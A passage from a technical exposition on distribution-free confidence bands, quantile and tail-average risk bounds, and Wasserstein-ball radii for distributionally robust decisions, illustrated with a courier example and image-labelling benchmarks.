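[ 2u + ν² ± ν√(ν² + 4u(1 − u)) ] / ( 2(1 + ν²) )

The smaller root gives the level of the sample quantile used as the lower limit, and the larger root gives the level for the upper limit. The published lower formula matches the smaller root, but the upper one has 1 − ν² in the denominator and 4u(1 + u) under the square root. The cause is a sign error in moving the ν²p² term across the inequality. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, ν is 0.46, and the published formula puts the upper limit for the median at level 1.30, so there is no finite limit. The correct level is 0.71. When ν is below 1, the error only makes the band wider.

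Even with the correct formula, the relative band is much wider in the centre than the constant-width band. At the median, its half-width is 0.23 for the distribution function and 0.21 after inversion, compared with 0.047 for the constant-width band at the same confidence. At the lowest levels, its upper limit is the sample quantile at level ν²/(1 + ν²), which is 0.18, compared with 0.047 for the constant-width band. This level shrinks roughly like (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n rate of the constant-width band, but the constants are so large that the relative band gives a tighter upper limit there only beyond about 33,000 observations.

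The inequality also fails at the ends. Below the smallest observation, F_n(x) is zero, so the inequality requires F(x) to be zero too, which is false for every continuous P. As a result, the larger root is below 1 for every u below 1. This gives a finite upper limit at every level, which is impossible without knowing the support, as shown above. Adding a term of order ν² to the right-hand side fixes the inequality.

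Reeve gives a band of the same type with smaller constants. At n = 1,000 and the same confidence, F_n can exceed F within this band by up to about 0.075 where F is 0.5 and about 0.019 where F is 0.01, so the band is already tighter than the constant-width band in the tail.

### Bands from order statistics

A different approach uses the order statistics, which are the sorted observations X_(1) ≤ … ≤ X_(n). For continuous P, F(X_(i)) has a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution, the same as the i-th smallest of n uniform numbers. This distribution is much narrower for the smallest and largest observations than for the middle ones.

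The Berk-Jones band uses these exact distributions. As *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* (2013) explains, we require each F(X_(i)) to lie between the c and 1 − c quantiles of its Beta distribution, and choose a small c so that all n requirements hold together with probability 1 − α. Every order statistic then has the same chance of falling outside its limits, whereas nearly all failures of the constant-width band occur near the centre. Since c depends only on n and α, we can compute it using uniform random numbers.

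This band is tighter than the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz band at the largest observation. All n uniform numbers lie below s with probability s^n, and setting this probability equal to c gives the lower limit c^(1/n) on F(X_(n)). For a one-sided 95% band with n = 1,000, c is about 0.001 and the limit is 0.993. The upper quantile curve therefore stays finite up to level 0.993, compared with 0.961 for the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz band, but the half-width at the median rises from 0.039 to about 0.05.

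*Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (2026) compares the Berk-Jones and constant-width bands for certifying a system's performance at a chosen failure probability. The Berk-Jones band gave the stronger guarantee at most failure probabilities, especially in the tails, while the constant-width band was slightly better at intermediate ones. Dümbgen and Wellner reduce the Berk-Jones band's disadvantage in the centre by adding a correction to the Berk-Jones statistic. For large samples, their band is at least as good everywhere as one that Art Owen derived from the Berk-Jones test in 1995, and in the central region the ratio of its width to Owen's tends to zero.

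### The band as an ambiguity set

The distributions whose quantile functions lie inside a band form an ambiguity set, just like a Wasserstein ball. Let L(u) and H(u) be the lower and upper curves. The expected loss is an average over quantile levels:

R(θ, P) = ∫₀¹ ℓ(θ, F⁻¹(u)) du

If the loss never falls as x rises, replacing F⁻¹(u) with H(u) can't lower the integrand at any level. The upper curve is itself a quantile function, so its distribution belongs to the set and attains the worst case:

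worst-case risk = ∫₀¹ ℓ(θ, H(u)) du

Finding the worst case requires no duality or search over distributions. The same distribution is worst for every increasing loss, and therefore for every decision with such a loss, whereas the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball depends on the loss. A one-sided band is enough for these losses because the lower curve doesn't affect the worst case. For a loss that first falls and then rises in x, such as the squared error of a forecast, the worst case follows the lower curve up to some level and the upper curve above it.

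The courier's cost increases with the delivery time, so we can use the upper curve. Suppose again that no delivery takes more than 15 days. With five observations, the one-sided 95% half-width is 0.547, and on the upper curve about 55% of parcels take 15 days, 20% take 9, 20% take 6 and 5% take 5. A promise of 6 days then costs €7.33 on average, while a promise of 15 days costs a fixed €4.50. Whenever the half-width exceeds 0.3, the 15-day promise is best regardless of the observed times, because each extra promised day costs €0.30 but saves €1 on more than 30% of parcels. The courier therefore needs at least 17 observations before the data can affect the decision.

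For a multidimensional X, we can still put a band around the losses ℓ(θ, X_1), …, ℓ(θ, X_n) of one decision, since these are single numbers. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) does this for the losses of predictive models. Unlike a band for X, this band only covers a decision fixed in advance. To choose among several candidates, the paper divides α by the number of candidates and computes a band for each. With 100 candidates and n = 1,000, the one-sided half-width rises from 0.039 to 0.062.

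### Bounds on the mean

Taking ℓ(θ, x) = x turns the upper curve into a confidence bound on the mean, an idea that T. W. Anderson published in 1969. Suppose that all values lie between 0 and 1, and let b be the one-sided half-width. The upper curve drops the lowest fraction b of the sample and puts the same amount of mass at 1. The bound is therefore

sample mean + b − ∫₀^b F_n⁻¹(u) du

The first two terms are Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound on the mean of a bounded variable. The integral can't be negative, so Anderson's bound is never worse than Hoeffding's. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021) also note this in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*. The improvement depends on the lowest observations. With 1,000 values spread evenly over the interval, Anderson's bound is 0.538 and Hoeffding's is 0.539. If all 1,000 are close to 0.9, the bounds are about 0.904 and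 0.939.

### Bounds on tail averages

The average loss in the worst cases is often more important than the overall mean. For a fraction τ, the tail average is

(1/τ) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du over levels from 1 − τ to 1

The tail average, known in finance as conditional value at risk, never falls when the quantile function rises, so the upper curve of the band gives its worst case. Snell and colleagues prove the same result for every non-negative weighting of the quantile levels. One band therefore bounds the mean, any single quantile and every tail average simultaneously, so an analyst can choose among them after seeing the data.

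Take 1,000 losses spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which is also the range of possible losses. The worst tenth of them average 0.95. The one-sided 95% band shifts levels by 0.0387, so the upper curve puts the top 3.87% of the mass at 1 and fills the rest of the worst tenth with sample values between 0.9387 and 1. The tail average is then

( 0.0387 + (1 − 0.9387²)/2 ) / 0.1 ≈ 0.981

The one-sided Berk-Jones band lowers this to about 0.97.

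A Wasserstein ball of order 1 gives a much looser bound here. The distance is the area between two distribution functions, so on an interval of length 1 the two-sided band justifies a 95% radius of 0.043. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) gives a general rule that moving a distribution by W_1 changes its tail average by at most W_1/τ. With τ = 0.1, this allows an increase of 0.43, which takes the bound past 1, the largest possible loss. A sharper rule would still give a bound of at least 1, because moving the entire worst tenth to 1 requires an average transport of only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the ball contains a distribution whose tail average is exactly 1.

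The band excludes that distribution because it would raise the quantile at level 0.91 from 0.91 to 1, above the upper curve's value of about 0.949. The ball limits only the total displacement, so the opponent can apply all of it to the worst tenth. This difference hardly matters for the mean, for which the ball gives 0.543 and the band gives 0.538.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, used the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality to derive bounds on the tail average, written as weighted sums of order statistics. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) shows that these sums agree with the tail average of a shifted distribution. In most of Thomas and Learned-Miller's experiments, their upper bound was tighter than Brown's (2007), but it can be looser when τ is small, because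 its margin grows like 1/τ and Brown's like 1/√τ.

The upper bound depends on the largest possible loss but not on the smallest. In the example above, allowing losses up to 2 instead of 1 would raise the bound from 0.981 to 1.368 without any change in the data. The original paper stated that the bound doesn't depend on the largest possible loss, an error that Thomas (2020) corrects in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*.

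### How conservative the bounds are in practice

Snell and colleagues tested several bands on image-labelling models, using the MS-COCO dataset and correcting for the number of candidate models. They also introduced a truncated Berk-Jones band, which drops the order statistics irrelevant to the quantile levels of interest, leaving more of the permitted error for the others. The table gives average guarantees over 1,000 random trials at 95% confidence. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov band is the constant-width band with an exactly computed half-width.

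| Method | Bound on the mean loss | Bound on the tail average |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov band | 0.142 | 0.971 |
| Berk-Jones band | 0.088 | 0.453 |
| Truncated Berk-Jones band | not reported | 0.419 |
| Best method designed for the mean | 0.055 | not applicable |
| Actual loss | 0.048 | 0.21 to 0.23 |

The shape of the band strongly affects the bound on the tail average, but even the best bound is twice the actual value. A method designed only for the mean bounds it more tightly than any band does, because its guarantee has to hold only for the mean.

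Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, bound risk without a confidence band. They sort n calibration losses, which divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins, and consider how many of m future losses will fall into each. If all losses are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, every possible list of bin counts is equally likely. For each list, they calculate the risk with every future loss set to the top of its bin. Their bound is the 1 − α quantile of these risks. It applies to the average or tail average of the m future losses, not directly to P.

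Shi and colleagues compared the methods in 1,000 repetitions with 200 calibration losses and 500 test losses. They chose how many labels a model should output so that the tail average of the share of missed labels stayed below a target. On MS-COCO, the truncated Berk-Jones band met the target every time, but it stayed 0.325 below the target on average and required 6.8 labels per image. The new method met the target in 96% of repetitions, stayed 0.082 below it on average and required 3.3 labels per image. A competing method with only a large-sample guarantee met the target in 84% of repetitions, which they count as a failure.

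They also state a finite-sample guarantee for their method. This is harder to prove than a guarantee for a band, because the lists of counts are equally likely only when both samples are random. Once the calibration losses are fixed, the counts depend on the unknown probability of each bin under P. The bound also applies to one chosen risk measure and doesn't define a set of distributions, so it can't replace a band when we need a limit on a Wasserstein distance.

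## The radius that one sample justifies

A confidence band limits the gap between F_n and F at every point. A Wasserstein ball needs a single number instead, and when P lies on an interval of known length D, the band supplies one. At order 1 the distance between P_n and P is the area between their distribution functions, which can't exceed the length of the interval times the largest gap:

W_1(P_n, P) ≤ D sup_t |F_n(t) − F(t)|

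By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, the largest gap is at most the band half-width b_n with probability at least 1 − α. The radius

ε = D b_n

is therefore valid at every sample size and for every P on the interval. For values between 0 and 1, a sample of 1,000 and 95% confidence, it is 0.043.

For the courier, whose delivery times lie between 0 and 15 days, five observations give a radius of 9.1 days. The best promise switches from 6 days to the riskless 15 once the radius reaches 2.1 days, so this sample can't affect the decision. A larger sample with the same proportions of fast and slow deliveries would need 95 observations to bring the radius below 2.1 days, compared with the 17 that the quantile band needed.

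Part of the difference arises because the formula treats the gap as b_n along the whole interval. Suppose 1,000 observations all fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The formula still gives 0.043, because it ignores where the data lie. The two-sided Berk-Jones band allows P at most about 0.0075 of its mass below the smallest observation and as much above the largest. The parts of the interval outside 0.4 to 0.6 have a total length of 0.8, so they add at most 0.8 × 0.0075 = 0.006 to the area. Between 0.4 and 0.6 the gap is at most about 0.053, which adds 0.011. The radius falls to 0.017 at the same confidence.

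### The least favourable distribution on an interval

For n = 1,000, the smallest radius that can be fixed in advance and work with 95% confidence for every P on [0, 1] lies between 0.031 and 0.043. The lower limit comes from the P that puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1. If a share p̂ of the sample equals 1, then W_1(P_n, P) = |p̂ − 1/2|. This distance exceeds 0.031 in 4.6% of samples, and any smaller radius fails in at least 5.4%.

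Cohen, Tegnér and Wiesel (2019), in *Bounding quantiles of Wasserstein distance between true and empirical measure*, argue that in large samples the lower end is essentially right. They start from a 1999 limit theorem by del Barrio, Giné and Matrán. For large n, the scaled error √n (F_n(t) − F(t)) behaves like B(F(t)), where B is a Brownian bridge, a random curve that starts and ends at zero and whose value at level u is normal with variance u(1 − u). Hence √n W_1(P_n, P) behaves like

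∫₀¹ |B(F(t))| dt

The variance u(1 − u) is largest at u = 1/2. A distribution with half its mass at each endpoint has F(t) = 1/2 at every t between them, so the error has the largest possible variance throughout the interval. The error is also the same random value, B(1/2), at each of these points, so errors at different t don't average out.

Their theorem covers every confidence level. In the limit of large n, the distribution with the largest quantile of W_1 is a mixture of this two-point distribution and the uniform distribution on the interval. All the weight goes to the two endpoints as the confidence level approaches 100%, and to the uniform part as it approaches zero. The second limit holds because a sample from the two-point distribution often splits almost evenly between the endpoints, which makes the distance nearly zero. The area between a uniform distribution and its sample adds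 up errors at many levels, which are rarely all near zero at once.

At high confidence the radius follows from the normal approximation to |p̂ − 1/2|, whose standard deviation before taking absolute values is 1/(2√n):

ε ≈ 1.96 / (2√n) = 0.98/√n

For n = 1,000 this radius is 0.031. The area formula gives 1.36/√n, so getting the same radius from it takes almost twice as many observations. The courier would need about 50 observations instead of the 95 required with the area formula.

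This gain comes with a weaker guarantee. The failure rate matches the stated α only in the limit as the sample grows and the confidence level approaches 100%, although Cohen and colleagues judge from simulations that the approximation is very good above 70% confidence. At n = 1,000 the unrounded value is 0.03099, which fails in 5.4% of samples for the two-point distribution. Rounding up to 0.031 happens to fix this because the sample share moves in steps of 0.001. An analyst who needs a proved finite-sample guarantee should use 0.043.

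### One interval for all Lipschitz functions

The radius limits the error of many averages at once. Call f a Lipschitz function if its slope never exceeds 1. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, whenever W_1(P_n, P) ≤ ε, the true mean of f(X) lies within ε of its sample mean for every such f. The asymptotic radius therefore gives the interval

sample mean of f(X) ± 1.96/(2√n)

for all Lipschitz functions on [0, 1] together.

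For a single f chosen in advance, the classical interval depends on the variance of f(X). The values of f(X) span a range of at most 1, so by Popoviciu's inequality their variance is at most 1/4. With this worst-case variance, the central limit theorem gives a half-width of 1.96/(2√n), the same as for the simultaneous intervals. Cohen and colleagues call it somewhat surprising that simultaneous coverage doesn't require wider intervals here.

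The two-point distribution explains this. Under that distribution, the error in the mean of f(X) is f(1) − f(0) times the error in the share of ones. The error in that share therefore determines the error for every function, so an interval that covers the steepest function also covers the rest. Other distributions have functions whose errors do not move together, but they also have smaller variances, which matter more at high confidence.

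However, this comparison uses the worst-case variance. If only one f matters and f(X) has a standard deviation of 0.1, the classical interval with n = 1,000 shrinks to ±0.006, while the Wasserstein interval stays at ±0.031. The wider interval is useful when the function depends on the data, as the loss of an optimised decision does.

### Why higher orders can be slower

For the two-point distribution, the distance at order r is

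W_r(P_n, P) = |p̂ − 1/2|^(1/r)

An error of 0.031 in the share produces a distance of 0.18 at order 2, 0.31 at order 3 and 0.42 at order 4. Since the share's error shrinks like n^(−1/2), the distance at order r shrinks like n^(−1/(2r)). Halving the distance takes 4 times as many observations at order 1, 16 times at order 2 and 256 times at order 4.

No distribution on a bounded interval requires a radius that shrinks more slowly with n than the one the two-point distribution requires. On an interval of length D, W_r ≤ W_1^(1/r) D^(1−1/r), so the order-1 radius D b_n gives a valid radius of D b_n^(1/r) at order r. For [0, 1] and n = 1,000, this radius is 0.21 at order 2, not far above the 0.18 that the two-point distribution requires.

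Many distributions do much better. For a uniform distribution on [0, 1], the expected squared distance at order 2 is exactly 1/(6n), so its square root is 0.013 at n = 1,000. For the two-point distribution the same quantity is 0.11, almost nine times as large. We can see where the difference comes from by following an error from the distribution function to the quantile function. At level u, F_n misses F by about √(u(1 − u)/n). To turn this vertical error into a horizontal one, divide by the slope of F, which is the density p:

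error of the sample quantile at level u ≈ √(u(1 − u)/n) / p(x), where x = F⁻¹(u)

Raising this to the power r and averaging over u gives, apart from a constant factor, n^(−r/2) times

J_r(P) = ∫ [F(x)(1 − F(x))]^(r/2) / p(x)^(r−1) dx

The exponent of p is r − 1, not r, because du = p(x) dx. If P has point masses, p is the density of the rest of the distribution, and 0/0 counts as 0.

This functional comes from Bobkov and Ledoux (2020), *One-dimensional empirical measures, order statistics, and Kantorovich transport distances*. According to Manole and colleagues, Bobkov and Ledoux show that the expected distance E[W_r(P_n, P)] shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2) if and only if J_r(P) is finite. Whether or not J_r(P) is finite, the expected distance is at most a constant times n^(−1/(2r)) if the tails are light enough for the integral of |x|^(r−1) √(F(x)(1 − F(x))) to be finite. Intermediate rates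 are possible, so an infinite J_r(P) rules out the n^(−1/2) rate but doesn't imply the n^(−1/(2r)) rate.

For r > 1, J_r is infinite if P has a gap, meaning an interval of zero density with mass on both sides, because the integrand's numerator is positive there and its denominator is zero. Manole and colleagues give the example of a distribution with half its mass spread evenly over (0, Δ₁) and half over (Δ₂, 1). J_r is finite if Δ₁ = Δ₂ and infinite if Δ₁ < Δ₂, however narrow the gap.

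A narrow gap has little effect until the sample is large. At order 2, moving the surplus on one side across a gap of width g adds about 0.4g²/√n to the expected squared distance, which would be about 1/(6n) without the gap. The two terms are equal at around 1,700 observations for a gap of 0.1, and at around 17 million for a gap of 0.01.

Tails can also make J_r infinite. For a normal distribution, J_r is finite only for r below 2, even though the support has no gap. At order 1 the density drops out of the formula, leaving J_1 = ∫ √(F(x)(1 − F(x))) dx. Gaps therefore don't make J_1 infinite, and on a bounded interval J_1 is at most half the interval's length.

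J_r determines when a radius that shrinks like n^(−1/2) is possible. We can't get a radius from J_r alone, because it depends on the unknown P, and no finite sample can rule out a gap in the density.

### When the range is unknown

All the radii so far assume that the distribution lies in a known interval. Without such an interval, no finite radius can cover every distribution on the line, for the same reason as with quantile bands. A sample can easily miss a small mass at a very distant point, so we need an assumption about the tails.

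The rate also depends on that assumption. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) considers a density proportional to |x|^(−q−1) beyond 1, which has finite moments only below order q. With a probability that doesn't vanish as n grows, the sample has no observation beyond n^(1/q), even though P has mass of order 1/n beyond twice that distance. This missing mass alone makes the order-1 distance at least of order n^(1/q)/n = n^(−(q−1)/q). For q = 1.5 the rate is n^(−1/3), slower than the usual n^(−1/2). On the line, the tail stops affecting the order-1 rate once P has a finite moment of some order above 2.

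### Why the rate falls with dimension

Now suppose X has d components, each between 0 and 1, and the distance between two points is their largest coordinate difference. The cube [0, 1]^d then has diameter 1 for every d.

The proof of the convergence rates, whose method Fournier and Guillin take largely from Dereich, Scheutzow and Schottstedt, works through successively finer scales. Cut the cube into 2^d smaller cubes of half the side, cut each of those again, and continue. After k rounds there are 2^(dk) cells of side 2^(−k). In a cell with probability q, the sample share misses q by about √(q/n). Summed over all cells, these misses come to at most √(2^(dk)/n). To correct them, we move that much mass over a distance of about 2^(−k), which costs roughly

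2^((d/2 − 1)k) / √n

The sign of d/2 − 1 determines the result.

- In one dimension the costs fall from round to round, so the coarsest scales dominate and the total is of order n^(−1/2).
- In two dimensions every round costs about the same. There are about log n rounds before the cells are too small to matter, and the bound is of order (log n)/√n.
- In three or more dimensions the costs rise. The finest useful scale dominates, at which there is about one observation per cell. Its cells have side n^(−1/d), and the total is of order n^(−1/d).

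A different argument shows that this last rate is unavoidable. Suppose P is uniform on the cube. Any plan that carries P to P_n must take the mass at each point at least as far as the nearest observation. The points within ρ of an observation fill at most a cube of side 2ρ, so n observations have at most n(2ρ)^d of the mass within ρ. Integrating the remaining share over ρ gives

W_1(P_n, P) ≥ d/(2(d + 1)) × n^(−1/d)

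for every possible sample of size n, even one that somebody has placed as evenly as possible. With 1,000 observations in ten dimensions, the distance is always at least 0.23.

At order r, the corresponding bounds are n^(−1/(2r)) when d < 2r and n^(−1/d) when d > 2r. The order therefore stops affecting the rate in high dimensions, because the distance to the nearest observation contributes more error than the split of mass between separate regions.

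In large samples, these rates contradict a conjecture by Cohen and colleagues that the result for intervals carries over to convex sets in any dimension, with the two most distant points as the limit at high confidence. They searched for the worst distribution on a three-by-three grid in the unit square, with samples of 100, and at 95% confidence found one with half the mass at each of two opposite corners. But the distance for this two-corner distribution shrinks like n^(−1/2), while for the uniform distribution on a square it shrinks only like √(log n / n), by a theorem of Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády that Fournier and Guillin cite. The difference is larger in three or more dimensions. They could not have seen this on nine grid points, because every distribution on finitely many points keeps the n^(−1/2) rate at order 1.

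### The Fournier-Guillin inequality and its radius

A rate for the expected distance says nothing about confidence. Fournier and Guillin also bound the probability of a large distance, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn built their radius on that bound. They assume that P is light-tailed in the sense that, for some exponent a > 1,

A = E[ exp(|X|^a) ] is finite

This holds for all bounded data. The standard normal distribution satisfies it for any a between 1 and 2, but the exponential and lognormal distributions fail. Under the assumption, for every n, every ε > 0 and every dimension except 2,

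Pr( W_1(P_n, P) ≥ ε ) ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ n ε^max(d,2)) if ε ≤ 1

Pr( W_1(P_n, P) ≥ ε ) ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ n ε^a) if ε > 1

where c₁ and c₂ depend only on a, A and d. Setting the first bound equal to α and solving for ε gives the radius

ε_n = ( log(c₁/α) / (c₂ n) )^(1/max(d,2))

for n ≥ log(c₁/α)/c₂. For smaller samples, the exponent is 1/a.

Except in two dimensions, halving this radius requires multiplying n by 2^max(d,2). The factor is 4 in one dimension, 1,024 in ten, and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ in a hundred. In two dimensions, the exponent contains (ε/log(2 + 1/ε))² instead of a plain power of ε. Reducing the radius from 0.1 to 0.05 then takes about 6.2 times as many observations, and the factor for each further halving falls towards 4 as the radius shrinks.

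Raising the confidence level has little effect on the radius by comparison, because the radius depends on α only through its logarithm. In ten dimensions, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence enlarges the radius by at most 9%.

This depends on the light tails. Fournier and Guillin prove a weaker inequality when P has only a finite moment of some order q above 2. For the Wasserstein distance of order 1, it adds a term that falls roughly like n(nε)^(−q), which is a power of ε rather than an exponential. With q = 3, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the part of the radius due to this term by about 3.7. The samples must also be independent. Fournier and Guillin extend their bounds on the expected distance to Markov chains and some other dependent sequences, but not their probability bounds, so their results give no radius for a courier whose delays cluster in bad weather.

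Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also use the formula to show that the optimal worst-case risk converges to the lowest achievable true risk with probability 1 as data accumulate, provided the error probabilities for successive sample sizes have a finite sum and the radius still tends to zero. They require that the loss grow at most linearly in x and take the higher value at any jump. They suggest, for example, α = exp(−√n). In ten dimensions, the radius then shrinks like n^(−1/20), so halving it requires about a million times as many observations.

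Computing the radius requires values for c₁ and c₂. Fournier and Guillin do not state them, and A depends on the unknown P, so the analyst would have to assume an upper limit for it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that the constants can be worked out from the proof, but that the probability of the resulting ball excluding P is then far below α. They also object that the formula uses only the sample size and nothing else from the data. For practical work they recommend calibrating a smaller radius on the data, but this proof of coverage does not apply to that radius.

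### A radius with explicit constants

Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, returned to these proofs to extract usable constants. For distributions on the unit cube, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, he bounds the expected order-1 distance by

- 2.42/n^(1/2) in one dimension
- (0.73 log n + 1)/n^(1/2) in two
- 3.72/n^(1/3) in three
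- 2.09/n^(1/5) in five
- 1.98/n^(1/100) in a hundred.

His general formula gives 1.81/n^(1/10) in ten dimensions.

To get from the expected distance to a 95% radius, we have to add an allowance for unlucky samples. Replacing one observation moves mass 1/n by at most 1, so by the triangle inequality it changes W_1(P_n, P) by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result for functions that depend only slightly on each observation, then gives

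Pr( W_1(P_n, P) ≥ E[W_1(P_n, P)] + t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

For α = 0.05 and n = 1,000, t is 0.039 in every dimension. In ten dimensions the radius is therefore 0.907 + 0.039 = 0.946.

The table gives 95% radii at order 1 for 1,000 observations in the unit cube. In the second column, the one-dimensional radius comes from the area formula, and the others come from adding 0.039 to Fournier's bounds. The third column gives a lower limit on any valid fixed radius. With a smaller radius, the ball would miss either the uniform distribution or a distribution with half its mass at each of two opposite corners more than 5% of the time.

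| Dimension | Radius that suffices | No valid radius is below | Factor in n that halves the Fournier-Guillin radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.031 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.031 | more than 4 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.038 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.46 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

No two distributions on this cube are more than 1 apart, so a ball of radius 1 contains all of them. In a hundred dimensions, Fournier's bound on the expected distance stays above 1 until n exceeds 10²⁹. In ten dimensions, the ball of radius 0.95 excludes hardly any distributions, and a million observations would reduce the radius to 0.46.

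Some of this comes from loose constants. In one dimension, the expected gap between F_n(t) and F(t) is at most 1/(2√n) at each t, so the expected distance is at most 0.5/√n, about a fifth of Fournier's bound. For four or more dimensions, he compares his constants with an asymptotic lower bound for the uniform distribution and finds them at most 5.6 times too large, a factor he hopes is pessimistic. But better constants could not bring the ten-dimensional radius below 0.23.

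Fournier's constant also depends on the norm. With Euclidean distance and P confined to a ball of diameter 1 in ten dimensions, it rises from 1.81 to 5.73, and the bound exceeds the diameter until n reaches about 38 million.

For data without a known range, his bounds contain a moment of P and a further factor, which is close to 1 only if P has finite high-order moments. In one dimension, P needs a finite moment of order 9.8 to keep this factor below 2. McDiarmid's inequality no longer applies to data without a known range, because one extreme observation can change the distance by any amount.

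### What the ball protects against in high dimensions

In one dimension, a radius of about 0.031 covered the errors of all Lipschitz functions, and the classical interval for a single function chosen in advance had the same half-width. In ten dimensions, that half-width is still 0.031, because the variance of f(X) is still at most 1/4, but the ball needs a radius of at least 0.23, more than seven times as large.

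The function responsible for this is the distance from x to the nearest observation. Its slope never exceeds 1 and its sample mean is zero, but its mean under the uniform distribution is at least 0.23. A ball that contains P has to be large enough to allow for this gap. The allowance would be necessary if an analyst could choose among all Lipschitz losses after seeing the data, because they could choose this one. The losses in a real decision problem are usually a much smaller family, such as linear predictors with a few coefficients, and their sample means can be accurate at sample sizes too small for P_n to be close to P. A smaller radius may therefore be enough for a guarantee that doesn't require the ball to contain P.

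W_1 can also shrink faster than the number of recorded variables suggests. If a distribution has mass at only two points, W_1 shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions. Fournier cites work by Dudley, by Boissard and Le Gouic, and by Weed and Bach in which the rate depends on the dimension of the set that carries P. Data with a hundred variables that lie on a three-dimensional surface would then give a rate of n^(−1/3). An analyst who relies on this has to assume a bound on that dimension, because a sample that lies near a surface doesn't prove that P has no mass elsewhere. Comparing one-dimensional projections of the data avoids the assumption but measures a different distance.

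## An upper confidence limit on the distance between two sampled distributions

The radius justified by one sample from P covers sampling error but not a shift between P and the deployment distribution Q. If we also have m observations from Q, and the data are single numbers, we can use a method by Manole and colleagues to compute a confidence interval for the distance between P and Q. A robust decision maker mainly needs the upper end of this interval. If the lower end is above zero, that is evidence of a shift.

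Their interval is for a trimmed distance, which ignores a fraction δ of the probability in each tail:

W_{r,δ}(P, Q) = ( (1/(1 − 2δ)) ∫ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)|^r du )^(1/r), with u running from δ to 1 − δ

Dividing by 1 − 2δ turns the integral into an average over the remaining levels. A gap of 0.1 at every level therefore gives a distance of 0.1 for every r and δ. Trimming is necessary because the bands have no finite limits at the extreme levels unless we assume something about the tails.

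### From two bands to one interval

Suppose 1,000 training values are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and 1,000 deployment values over the interval from 0.1 to 1.1. In these idealised samples, the training quantile at level u is u and the deployment quantile is u + 0.1, apart from steps of 0.001. If P and Q are the uniform distributions on the two intervals, the true distance between them is 0.1 at every order.

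The first step is to put a band around each sample quantile function, with error probability α/2 for each. The constant-width band then has half-width

b_n = √( log(4/α) / (2n) )

which is 0.0468 for n = 1,000 and α = 0.05. Write L_F and H_F for the lower and upper curves of the training band, and L_G and H_G for those of the deployment band. At the median, the training band runs from 0.453 to 0.547 and the deployment band from 0.553 to 0.647.

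Next, find the largest and smallest gaps that the two bands allow at each level. The gap is largest when one quantile lies at the top of its band and the other at the bottom:

B(u) = max{ H_F(u) − L_G(u), H_G(u) − L_F(u) }

It is smallest when the two quantiles are as close as the bands permit, and it is zero if the bands overlap:

A(u) = max{ L_F(u) − H_G(u), L_G(u) − H_F(u), 0 }

At the median of the example, B is 0.647 − 0.453 = 0.194 and A is 0.553 − 0.547 = 0.006.

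Whenever both bands hold, the true gap |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| lies between A(u) and B(u) at every level. Raising all three to the power r keeps their order, and so does averaging over the levels from δ to 1 − δ. Taking the r-th root then gives the interval

( average of A(u)^r )^(1/r) ≤ W_{r,δ}(P, Q) ≤ ( average of B(u)^r )^(1/r)

In the example, A and B are the same at every level, so the averaging gives the same interval at every order. With δ = 0.05, the 95% interval is [0.006, 0.194]. With 10,000 observations in each sample, b_n falls to 0.0148 and the interval narrows to [0.070, 0.130].

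Deployment data are often scarcer than training data. With 10,000 training values and 1,000 deployment values, the half-widths are 0.0148 and 0.0468, and the interval is 0.038 to 0.162. Even unlimited training data would narrow it only to 0.053 to 0.147.

### Why the coverage needs no assumptions about P or Q

Each band fails with probability at most α/2, so by the union bound both hold with probability at least 1 − α, and the rest of the derivation is arithmetic. The bands come from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which holds for every distribution on the real line, so P and Q may have point masses, gaps or infinite means.

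The observations within each sample must be independent, but the two samples may depend on each other, because the union bound holds for any dependence between the two bands' failures. The interval is therefore valid even when a hospital measures the same patients on an old machine and a new one. If the two samples are independent, each band can have an error probability of 2.53% instead of 2.5%, which hardly changes its width.

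The event that both bands hold does not depend on r or δ, so the statement holds simultaneously for all orders and trimming constants. An analyst can therefore choose both after looking at the data. The bands also show, at the same confidence, which quantiles have moved and in which direction.

An interval with valid coverage can still have an infinite upper limit. This happens if δ is smaller than the half-width of either band, because B(u) is then infinite near the ends of the trimmed range. For δ = 0.05, each sample needs at least 877 observations to avoid this.

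The interval is quite conservative because it must be valid for every pair of distributions. Suppose P = Q and both samples have the same large size n. The interval excludes zero only if the two sample distribution functions differ by more than 2b_n somewhere, which has a probability of about 0.03%, far below the permitted 5%. The interval allows for both samples erring by the maximum in opposite directions, which rarely happens when the samples are independent.

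A robust decision maker who centres the ambiguity set on the training sample needs an upper limit on the distance from P_n to Q. P_n is known, so only Q needs a band, and this band can use the full error probability α. With 1,000 deployment values, the band's half-width is 0.043, and the upper limit in the example falls from 0.194 to 0.143.

### What the triangle inequality gives instead

The one-sample radii lead to a simpler limit, since

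W_r(P, Q) ≤ W_r(P, P_n) + W_r(P_n, Q_m) + W_r(Q_m, Q)

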